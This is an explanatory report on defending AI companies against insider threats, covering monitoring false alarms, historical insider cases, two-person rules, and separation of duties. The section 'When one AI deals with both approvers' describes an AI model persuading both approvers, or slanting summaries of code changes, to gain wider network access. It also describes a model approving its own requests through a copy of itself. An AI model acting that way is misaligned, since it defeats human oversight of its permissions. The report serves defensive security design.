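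If a company has 5,000 staff and its software wrongly flags a loyal employee on 0.1 per cent of days, the software will produce about 5 false alarms a day (5,000 × 0.001), or about 1,800 a year if it runs every day. If the false alarms fell at random, a loyal employee would have about a 31 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). Vetting has the same base-rate problem, but monitoring repeats the test every day.

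Suppose the company has five real insider threats a year and the software flags four of them. An analyst would see one genuine case every three months, among more than 450 false ones. The company could limit its investigations to flagged people who also have a second warning sign, such as a resignation, a disciplinary record or a colleague's report. Say 2 per cent of loyal staff have such a sign on file at any time, and three of the four flagged threats do.

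| Rule for opening an investigation | False alarms a year | Threats caught, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alarm alone | 1,825 | 4 | 1 in 457 |
| Software alarm plus a personnel warning, if the two are unrelated in loyal staff | 37 | 3 | 1 in 13 |
| The same, if loyal staff with a warning set off the software ten times as often as others | 309 | 3 | 1 in 104 |

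Combining signals removes most of the false alarms but misses one threat. The last row is probably more realistic, because loyal people who are about to leave also behave oddly. They save examples of their work, forward personal emails and clear out old files. When one event, such as a resignation, causes both signals, the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

A strict two-signal rule also misses some threats. Flynt (2026) points out in *OrgForge-IT*, a test of AI models on simulated company records, that an engineer who carelessly leaves a password in shared code may produce only one signal. A single signal should be enough for a few actions, such as copying model weights or switching off a log. For everything else, a company can use the second signal to decide which alarms to check first, without ignoring the rest.

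People stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false, even if there are only five a day. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. They crossed four fences and set off several detectors. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system was giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of responding. Some inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work.

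Managers can test whether reviewers are still paying attention, but only if the test is a surprise. Years before the break-in, the contractor guarding Y-12 told its staff up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards' scores were "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

### Nidal Hasan and Bruce Ivins

Hasan was a US Army psychiatrist at Walter Reed, a military hospital in Washington. Over several years he told colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombings could be justified, and he defended Osama bin Laden. An FBI-led counterterrorism team in San Diego also found emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. On 5 November 2009 Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas.

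Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why so many people failed to act. The army kept two sets of records on each officer. The local base kept the detailed set and destroyed it when the officer moved on. The set that followed him contained only yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and every rating Hasan received was positive. The San Diego office wanted an investigation, but the case belonged to a team in Washington that thought it less urgent. That team checked only the positive reports and concluded that the emails were research. Nobody interviewed Hasan or spoke to his colleagues, and each office believed the other was watching for further messages.

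His supervisors also had reasons to keep quiet. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for political statements would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer to Fort Hood, where other officers would be responsible for him. The army used the phrase "packaged for export" for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another unit would take him.

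Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent them, but he killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The case never went to trial, and a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from.

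With a judge's permission, a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff studied Ivins's medical records. Its 2011 report concluded that his long psychiatric history should have barred him from working with anthrax, and that the army could have discovered that history by following up on information available to it. The evidence was scattered. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague. The laboratory's entry records showed that he spent unusually long evenings there alone shortly before the letters were posted.

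All this looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Many scientists work late, and many people who see a psychiatrist are not dangerous. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the institute, and the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

Bunn and Sagan think Ivins probably wanted to revive interest in anthrax research, including his own vaccine work, and may not have meant to kill anyone. Investigators looking for sympathy with al-Qaeda would have found none. An AI company that looked only for greed or foreign contacts could likewise miss an operator who weakened a safeguard to prove that it didn't work.

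They also warn that organisations that see their staff as an elite praise their loyalty to keep up morale, and then come to believe that betrayal happens only elsewhere. AI companies, which hire small numbers of highly sought-after people, are at obvious risk of this. But workplaces without an elite miss warning signs too. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power stations between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report such remarks, but apparently nobody did. Police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

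In both cases, people working in different places had seen serious warning signs, but nobody put the signs together. The army could have kept one full file that followed each person, and the army and the FBI could each have made one named official responsible for a warning until that official closed it in writing. Staff are also more likely to report a troubled colleague if they expect the employer to help him rather than sack him.

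### What monitoring does to loyal staff

Monitoring has drawbacks even when it works. A 2022 meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled 70 samples of workers from earlier studies. Electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10). It had no measurable relationship with performance. Monitored workers also reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or taking property (0.09). A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, with 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, likewise found more stress and no gain in performance. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive.

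A correlation can't show that monitoring causes misbehaviour, since employers may watch people more closely where there is already trouble. But Chase Thiel and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment, in which people told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. They apparently felt less responsible for their conduct, and the effect weakened when they thought their employer treated them fairly.

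These effects are small, and most of the research concerns employers who measure productivity. An engineer may mind much less if the company logs access to model weights than if it counts her keystrokes. Still, a disgruntled employee is more dangerous and less likely to report a colleague, so resentment of monitoring could offset some of the gain in detection. Monitoring can also expose whistleblowers, as it did with scientists at the Food and Drug Administration.

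The law limits monitoring more in Europe than in the United States. American federal law generally allows employers to monitor their own systems, especially with employees' consent, though some states, including New York, require them to give notice. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need and to use it only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. A company may therefore not be free to combine travel claims or sick notes with other signals in a security system. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because its courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages without properly warning him.

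Since February 2025, EU law has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data. Software that scans written messages for resentment falls outside the ban but is still subject to the GDPR.

### Do AI tools improve detection?

AI models can read messages, code and tickets that older software could only count, and they don't get bored. So far, the public evidence that they catch more insiders comes mostly from simulations.

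Flynt created 51 days of records for an imaginary company with three employees who caused problems, one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Only 106 of the 2,904 records came from their misconduct. Ten AI models first picked out suspicious activity and then gave a verdict on each person. Some judged everyone correctly, but models with equally accurate verdicts differed a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms about normal activity. A company that chose a model by its verdicts alone could overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

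In one scenario, the attacker tricked a colleague over the phone and then logged in with the colleague's account. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the colleague. An analyst who trusted that result would accuse an innocent employee and leave the attacker in place.

Easy tests also make these tools look better than they are. Researchers often use simulated logs that CERT published. Flynt reports that existing detectors average 0.99 on these logs, where 1 means finding every threat with no false alarms. They averaged 0.83 on a newer and more varied set, and data from real offices is messier than either.

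*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines a common design, in which a model learns what ordinary working days look like and flags the days it predicts badly. Each day's score partly reflected who the worker was, because it included how well the model predicted details such as the person's role and personality ratings. When Angdembay scored only behaviour, the chance that the model ranked a day of an insider's wrongdoing as more suspicious than one of the same person's normal days rose from 68 to 85 per cent. A company can make this change with little effort, and it should also be fairer to people with unusual jobs.

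Explanations of the alarms were less reliable. Researchers can look inside a model for patterns that are more active on the days of an attack and present them as the reason for an alarm. But removing the patterns that Angdembay tested affected the model's predictions no more on attack days than on normal ones, and small changes to the test setup could erase the apparent effect. A manager shouldn't discipline anyone based on such an explanation, but should treat the alarm as a reason to look at what the person did.

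AI companies would naturally use their own models to review their operators' logs, but a misaligned model shouldn't be the one judging whether an operator who is helping it is acting suspiciously. Official advice doesn't yet deal with this. CISA updated its insider threat guide in September 2026 and added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* notes that the guide leaves out insider risk created by AI systems themselves.

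### Who watches the people who monitor?

Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, worked in the part of the FBI that hunted spies. He searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and changed how he met his Russian contacts whenever he felt in danger. He also avoided job moves that he knew would lead to a polygraph test. Guards pose a similar problem. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities.

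At an AI company, the equivalent people are the analysts who close alerts and the administrators who run the logging. Several of the programmers in CERT's cases deleted or altered logs. Gardner and colleagues advise that an administrator should have no control over the audit of her own work. They add that a firm with only one administrator can send the logs to an independent reviewer. The reviewer should receive the logs as they are written, because an administrator who collected them herself could edit them before sending them.

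The company should also log every search of the monitoring system and have someone outside the security team read the logs. A search for one's own name, or for a colleague who isn't under investigation, would raise an alert. This protects the staff as well as the models, because analysts can read the debts, disciplinary records and private messages that such a system stores, all of which could be used for blackmail.

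## How much protection does a two-person rule give?

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. It can stop one corrupt or mistaken administrator from doing damage, whereas monitoring usually finds misuse afterwards. How well the rule works depends mostly on how likely the two people are to collude or make the same mistake.

### Missile keys, bank vaults and software

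American Minuteman missile crews work under the best-known two-person rule. When a launch order arrives, two officers in an underground control centre compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, the officers turn two launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second control centre must verify the order and turn its own keys, so a launch takes four people.

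Many banks protect their vaults in a similar way, with two keys or with a combination split between employees. Software companies usually apply the rule by requiring approval. An engineer proposes a change to code or to a permission, and the system won't apply it until a colleague agrees. Amazon's cloud service lets customers set how many members of a team must approve a protected operation, and a request lapses if they don't respond in time.

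With both the missile keys and the software approval, the action can't happen without both people. Under a weaker version of the rule, a colleague only watches, or reads the log the next morning, and may be too late to prevent anything.

The US Air Force also requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Airlines tried a version without that condition. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. A flight attendant can open the door for the captain but may not recognise a wrong setting on the autopilot. By 2017 the German airlines had dropped the procedure because they had decided it didn't make flights safer.

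The missile crews' rule doesn't protect against a bad order from the president, who needs nobody's consent to give one. The officers check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is sensible. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Two engineers could similarly carry out an executive's bad order to widen a model's permissions if they checked only that it was authentic.

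### Any k of n

In the general form of the rule, any k of n key-holders must agree. Cryptographers can enforce this with mathematics instead of locks, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a secret number unlocks a set of model weights, and any two key-holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number, then gives each key-holder a different point elsewhere on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. If the rule requires three people, a parabola replaces the line.

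A company choosing k and n has to balance the risk of betrayal against the risk that nobody can act. The table is based on two invented figures, a 0.001 probability that each key-holder is corrupt and a 10 per cent chance that each is unreachable, with all of these events treated as independent.

| Rule | Chance that enough key-holders are corrupt to act | Chance that too few can be reached |
|---|---|---|
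| 2 of 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| 2 of 100 | 1 in 216 | Almost zero |

In the last row, any engineer may approve any other engineer's change, which is a common and convenient arrangement. Among 100 staff, the chance of at least one corrupt person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, and the chance of at least two is about 0.5 per cent. If two corrupt engineers can find each other, the risk to the company is far higher than one in a million.

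### The effect of a common cause

The one-in-a-million figure for a single pair comes from multiplying 0.001 by 0.001, which is only valid if one person's corruption has nothing to do with the other's. A common cause is one event or influence that defeats several safeguards at once. Let p be the chance that a person is corrupt and β the share of that chance that comes from a common cause. In the worst case, where the common cause always affects both partners, the chance that both are corrupt is

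βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of corruption has a common cause, the chance that both people are corrupt is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about 1 in 9,900. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which doesn't shrink when the company adds more people.

| People who must agree | No common cause | 1% of corruption has a common cause | 10% has a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
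| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the common cause is 10 per cent, adding a third approver achieves almost nothing, but cutting the common cause to 1 per cent makes a pair of approvers about nine times safer. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note that backup components in machines also rarely fail independently, although adding one generally still lowers the chance of failure.

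Nobody has measured β for pairs of approvers. In a database of insider crimes cited by Bunn and Sagan, about 10 per cent involved more than one insider. A tenth therefore seems a reasonable guess for β, although a share of crimes is not the same quantity. Security managers tend to assume something much lower. Bunn surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said this of a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb.

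### Why partners should be assigned

When engineers can choose their own approvers, an honest one will often pick a friend or whoever answers fastest, and a corrupt one will pick an accomplice. Assigning approvers removes that choice, but when they are assigned also matters.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers, two of whom are colluding, and draws up random pairs each morning. The two have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired on a given day, but they can read the rota and wait. Over 250 working days, they have a 92 per cent chance of being paired at least once (1 − (98/99)²⁵⁰). If the company draws the approver at random after each request, waiting doesn't help, because every request has a 98 in 99 chance of going to an honest colleague and each attempt risks exposure.

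Staff also shouldn't be able to influence the draw by swapping shifts, pleading illness or withdrawing a request and submitting it again. Two of Indira Gandhi's guards swapped shifts and pleaded illness on the day they killed her.

### The guards who killed Indira Gandhi

In June 1984 the Indian army stormed the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest site, to remove armed separatists. The operation killed many people and damaged one of the temple's most sacred buildings. Prime Minister Gandhi received death threats, and officials posted extra guards at her home. Bunn and Sagan quote the officer in charge of her personal security as saying he had planned for an attack from outside. Other officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she led a secular country and didn't want to remove people from one community.

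Two Sikh policemen, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot Indira Gandhi on 31 October 1984 as she walked from her house to her office. Beant Singh was a long-standing guard and a favourite of hers, and Satwant Singh was new. *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)* (Oza, 1988), a judgment of India's Supreme Court, describes how they came to be together. Both men knew when she would pass through a gate between the two buildings. Beant Singh swapped duties with a colleague to be at the gate. Satwant Singh was due elsewhere but said he had dysentery, and his superiors moved him to the sentry booth beside the gate because it was near a latrine.

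*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those where one failure causes the next and those where both have the same outside cause. This case had elements of both. The attack on the temple angered both guards, and the prosecution said that Kehar Singh, an uncle of Beant Singh's wife, had influenced Beant Singh and, through him, Satwant Singh. The court upheld Kehar Singh's conviction for conspiracy.

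Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for political reasons. But excluding every Sikh would have punished many loyal guards for the actions of two. A ban on informal swaps would have treated everyone alike and might have kept those two apart. Gandhi still wouldn't have been safe, because the second guard was there only to watch the first, and either man could have shot her alone.

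### The Northern Bank robbery

The vault at the Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast had a real two-person rule, and the robbers defeated it by controlling both key-holders. On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, masked men went to bank employee Chris Ward's home, and others dressed as police officers went to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. According to RTÉ, the gang held Ward's family hostage and drove him to McMullan's house. 4NI's *Northern Bank trial collapses* reports that the robbers told both men to go to work as normal the next day or their families would die. Both men complied, and the gang drove away with £26.5 million.

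Both men may have been honest, so an estimate of how often staff are corrupt would not have measured this risk. The gang coerced them both, which gave their failures a common cause. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found such coercion often succeeds.

Prosecutors later charged Ward with being the gang's inside man. They claimed he had manipulated the work rota so that he and McMullan would be on duty together, according to IrishCentral's *Northern Bank trial collapses*. The case failed in October 2008 when they could no longer support that claim, and the judge found him not guilty. Ward had spent years under suspicion, and other employees may have learned from his case that a victim of coercion can be prosecuted.

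A vault that needed a third person in another city would have been harder to rob, if the gang didn't know who that person was. Picking approvers at random after each request has the same advantage, because a gang can't take hostages the night before if nobody yet knows who will have to approve. The company would also have to keep the list of possible approvers private, or at least make it long enough that threatening everyone on it is impractical.

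### Can extra people make security worse?

After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear sites hurried to hire more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less safe.

The first is common cause. Sagan uses the example of jet engines in extracts reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first one stops, but each engine can also explode and destroy the others, so beyond some number an extra engine does more harm than good. Similarly, an extra guard can turn out to be working for the enemy.

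The second is shirking. People tend to check less carefully when they know that someone else will check. This is a problem with backup guards but not with backup engines, because guards know they have backup.

The third is overconfidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold stiffened both. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more of the blame on NASA's procedures for deciding which risks were acceptable.)

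Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had assumed the strength of these effects rather than measured it. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions in which each extra guard lowers that chance by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, calculated from their assumptions.

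| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 15% of current level | Bunn: each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan and Bunn disagree sharply about the value of a sixth guard but hardly at all about that of a second, who helps even on Sagan's assumptions. If one guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, adding a second stops being useful only if shirking pushes each guard's effectiveness below 50 per cent. Bunn adds that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible where there were too few people before, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule.

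In the computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), common-cause failure was the only problem that made security fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse, while overconfidence brought the site closer to the point of failure. These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness by more than 45 per cent. *Redundancy and Reliability*, however, uses a mathematical model of free-riding to show that shirking alone can make a team with more backup less reliable. The remedy in Ghaffarzadegan's model was to increase supervision along with the number of guards.

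Other replies questioned whether guards count as backups. George Apostolakis pointed out that a backup pump can do the whole job of the pump it replaces, while a guard may not be able to defend a site alone. John Carroll thought redundancy mainly makes people feel safe. Safety engineers who prefer to remove hazards are more critical of redundancy, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* ranks it among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. An AI company might remove a hazard by deleting a permission that nobody needs, so there is no use of it to approve.

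### Approvals without review

Sagan's argument about shirking matters most for two-person rules, because a second approver who never looks adds no protection. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines at an Australian children's hospital, where many doses required a second nurse's check. They reported in 2021 that of 3,563 such doses, about 1 per cent received an independent check. In more than 90 per cent, the second nurse already had information from the first about what the answer should be. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to check a dose that didn't require it, though they may have chosen doses where they were already being careful.

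Extra reviewers don't necessarily help. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis capsule, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down and no reviewer had noticed. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, although a single case can't show that fewer would have caught it.

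Careful approvers can also share a mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent almost $900 million of its own money. Its rules required three people to approve the payment, and all three did. They believed that filling in one field in the software would keep that money inside the bank, but the software required them to fill in three fields. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. The bank spent two years in court before judges ruled that it could recover the money.

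### When one AI deals with both approvers

An AI system can be a common cause of error in a way that a human insider seldom can, because the same model may talk to both approvers. Suppose a model requests wider network access to finish a task. If it persuades the first approver, it can use the same argument on the second, and it may know which objections the first one raised. In experiments, conversations with AI have changed people's views and choices, so approvers who both discuss the request with the model are less independent than two who don't.

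The model may influence them even if it never talks to them. Approvers short of time will want a summary of a long code change, and a model will often write it. If the summary leaves out a harmful line, both may miss it. A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gives an idea of how much a shared source can matter. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. If two of them had rated each scan separately with the same suggestion, the chance that both were wrong would have risen from about 3 per cent to about 30 per cent, without their ever speaking to each other. (This assumes that they had no other errors in common.)

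A company could make the second approver an AI, which would be quick, wouldn't tire and couldn't be coerced by threats to its family. But if it is a copy of the model that made the request, the company has in effect let the model approve its own request. A different model is better, but perhaps not by much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. It is therefore safer to add an AI as an extra reviewer that can block a request or send it to a person than to replace one of the two people with an AI.

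### Restoring independence

Several conditions would make two approvers more independent.

- The company draws the second approver after the request, from another team with a different manager and no bonus that depends on the result.
- She understands the system well enough to recognise a harmful change, as the Air Force requires.
- She reads the actual change, not only a summary, and the model that would benefit can't contact her about it.
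- She records her decision before she sees the first approver's, unlike the nurses.
- She can refuse without having to justify herself to the person who is waiting.

A company can test whether these measures work by planting harmful requests and sending each to two approvers separately. If each approver misses 10 per cent and their errors are independent, both will miss the same request about 1 per cent of the time. If they both miss the same 6 per cent, they share a weakness, perhaps the same training or summarising tool, and adding a third approver like them would help little. The test measures mistakes and inattention, but not whether the same bribe, threat or cause would win over both approvers, since a corrupt approver would probably reject a harmful request that has nothing to do with her.

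### What delay costs

If a company makes 200 changes to code and permissions a day and a careful check takes ten minutes, the second approvers need about 33 hours a day, or the full working time of at least four people. If the company limits the strict rule to the ten changes that widen a model's access or expose its weights, the approvers need less than two hours. The other 190 can go through ordinary review, but someone has to decide which changes get the strict check, and a corrupt engineer will try to make hers look routine.

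The wait for approval may be a bigger drawback than the work of checking. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat security rules, propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords because they want to get the job done. Under a slow two-person rule, they might share logins or approve each other's requests unread. A company can reduce the temptation by having enough approvers on duty to answer within minutes and by letting staff request predictable changes the day before.

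Waiting for a second person is most dangerous in an emergency. An engineer who discovers that a supposedly closed test network is connected to the internet shouldn't need anyone's approval to disconnect it. One person should be able to stop a model or narrow its permissions, but restarting it or widening them should require two. A malicious or nervous employee could then interrupt work for no good reason, but the company can undo an unnecessary shutdown within hours, whereas it can't recall leaked weights.

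## How should jobs and permissions be divided when no operator is fully trusted?

Casino managers assume that some of their staff will steal, so they divide the work to make stealing hard for everyone. They then don't need to identify dishonest staff in advance, which vetting does badly. AI companies could copy much of this approach.

### Casinos and drug factories

In *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) looked for practices that nuclear sites could borrow from casinos and from makers of a prescription narcotic with a high street value. They interviewed security managers at a few American facilities, all of whom wanted to stay anonymous. The results rely on the managers' own accounts of what they do, so they don't show how much theft those practices prevent.

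A casino has two separate teams watching for theft. Security officers patrol the floor, and a surveillance team monitors the cameras from closed rooms. The surveillance team doesn't report to the general manager, in case the manager has something to hide. Senior staff sometimes take part in thefts. ASIS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2009) describes the arrest of a Californian casino employee for embezzling more than $400,000. Investigators believed a cash supervisor had helped him.

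Opening the casino vault takes both a cashier and a security employee. Whenever cash or chips change hands, both people sign for the amount. At least once a day, staff take the cash to a count room, where two people from different organisations, typically a cashier and someone from the gaming commission, count it on camera. People with different bosses are less likely to share a grudge or trust each other enough to plan a theft, so two colleagues from one team would be a weaker check. ASIS reports that three slot-machine technicians at one Las Vegas casino worked together to create false jackpots and stole an estimated $1 million or more.

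Drug factories rely more on measurement. Two workers weigh the active ingredient when it leaves the vault and again when it reaches the production line. The factory makes the pills in fairly small batches and tests random pills from each. If the pills contain too little of the drug and nobody can find a production fault, security staff investigate a possible theft.

Measuring material in small batches makes theft easier to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that measurements are typically wrong by 1 per cent. In a single run of 1,000 kilograms, a thief could take 10 kilograms and the loss would look like ordinary error. If the factory splits the run into 100 batches of 10 kilograms, the typical error in each is 0.1 kilograms. The thief could still take 0.1 kilograms from every batch, or 10 kilograms in all. But random errors partly cancel out, so over 100 batches they would typically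 add up to only about 1 kilogram (0.1 × √100), and the 10-kilogram loss would be obvious.

The factory's security manager and a second team that checks compliance with drug laws both report to company headquarters rather than to the head of the site. Casinos don't search their customers, and for staff Bunn and Glynn describe clothing rules rather than searches. Workers at drug factories wear uniforms without pockets, and casino staff wear short sleeves and either have no pockets or cover them with an apron. Routine searches are more common at nuclear sites, where international guidelines recommend them at the entrances and exits of sensitive areas.

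Both industries leave gaps. One casino dismisses cashiers whose counts are wrong by more than a set amount over twelve months, so a cashier who learns the limit can steal just under it and keep the job. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium in the same way. Some drug makers put about 1,005 pills in a bottle labelled 1,000 to avoid falling short, and nobody has to account for the extra five. Casinos can tolerate small losses, and their managers thought a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed. An AI company can't tolerate even one theft of its model weights, because that is enough to lose control of them.

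### What carries over to software

The direct equivalent of signing for cash is a log that ties each action to a named person. Counting is harder to adapt, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Counting the official copies of a model's weights won't reveal an unofficial one, so the company has to record every time someone reads or copies the files.

Permissions are easier to check than cash because software can compare the permissions in force with the approved list every day, with no measurement error that could hide a theft. The approved list can still be wrong about the real network, as it was when Anthropic's test machines were online without anyone knowing. So somebody should also try to reach the internet from inside each network that is meant to be closed.

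A workstation that can't write to a memory stick serves the same purpose as a casino uniform without pockets, and software that inspects outgoing data is like a search at the door. Casinos use chips partly because they have no value in themselves, which deters casual thieves. Encrypted weights that only the company's own machines can decrypt would be similarly unattractive, though a thief with access to those machines could get around the encryption.

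### Limits and the failures they prevent

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. It stops people from taking things they don't need for their work, such as the plans for unreleased products that salespeople stole in some of the cases Gardner and colleagues collected. It doesn't stop people from abusing access they do need, which is common. In *Insider Crime* (1990), Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues studied 62 crimes by employees that resembled possible attacks on American nuclear weapons programmes. In 24 of the 32 crimes that employees committed with outsiders, the employee had daily access to what was stolen.

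Separation of duties divides a task so that no single role can complete it. This prevents one person from both doing something and controlling the evidence of it. In one of Gardner and colleagues' cases, an executive director wrote cheques to himself, recorded the organisation's usual suppliers as the payees, and altered the bank statements to match. A colleague who received the statements directly from the bank could have caught him.

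A written rule isn't enough to keep duties separate. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, a bank manager hid illegal transfers by telling his tellers he needed to borrow their terminals and identification numbers, and they didn't question his authority. Software that required a fingerprint for each approval would have made this harder and given the tellers an easy way to say no.

Compartments divide code, models and documents so that access to one part doesn't give access to the rest. They prevent a single dishonest employee from exposing everything, which was the worry about OpenAI's shared code repository. But they can keep anyone from seeing all the warnings together, as happened when the army and the FBI each held part of the evidence about Nidal Hasan. A company that compartmentalises its research should still send every report about staff behaviour to one place.

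Rotation means moving people between posts, so that a newcomer regularly sees what her predecessor was doing. Hoffman and colleagues thought that rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of the 12 crimes in their study that employees committed together. In 11 of these, security had depended largely on trusting the people in charge. But rotation takes experts away from systems they understand and increases the number of people who have held a sensitive post. Rotation makes security worse if people keep their old permissions when they move.

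Drug makers cut off departing staff from buildings and computers immediately, whatever the reason for leaving. Closing the person's own account may not be enough. A network engineer at a retail company created a remote-access pass for an employee who didn't exist. A month after the company dismissed him, he used the false name to persuade the IT department to activate the pass. Some months later he used the pass to delete servers and mailboxes, causing more than $200,000 in damage. The company needed to check that every account belonged to a real employee, a quick task that is often neglected.

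If administrators can't alter logs, they can't use them to hide a change or to make a colleague look guilty, as some culprits in Gardner and colleagues' collection did. Backups need the same protection because a company can't return to a safe configuration if the culprit has destroyed the backups. Gardner and colleagues recommend that one person make the backups and another restore them, with surprise tests that restore the system to its state on a random date.

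The last limit is on how much data can leave. For two years, a financial analyst came to the office every Sunday and copied the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants to a memory stick. He and an accomplice sold each batch for $500. His employer had banned memory sticks and disabled them on nearly all its computers, but he found a computer it had missed. If his account could have opened only 500 records a day, each batch would have taken 40 days.

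Caps like this suit model weights because the files are huge. To use invented figures again, someone limited to 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to remove a two-terabyte model. These caps offer almost no protection for a ten-page description of how the company trained the model. For small, valuable documents, a company must rely on compartments and on approval before anything leaves. Gardner and colleagues suggest a procedure in which an employee's manager and the owner of the data both approve a transfer, and a third person copies the files. They warn that staff can bypass the procedure by emailing the files unless software checks email too.

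### Security staff need the same limits

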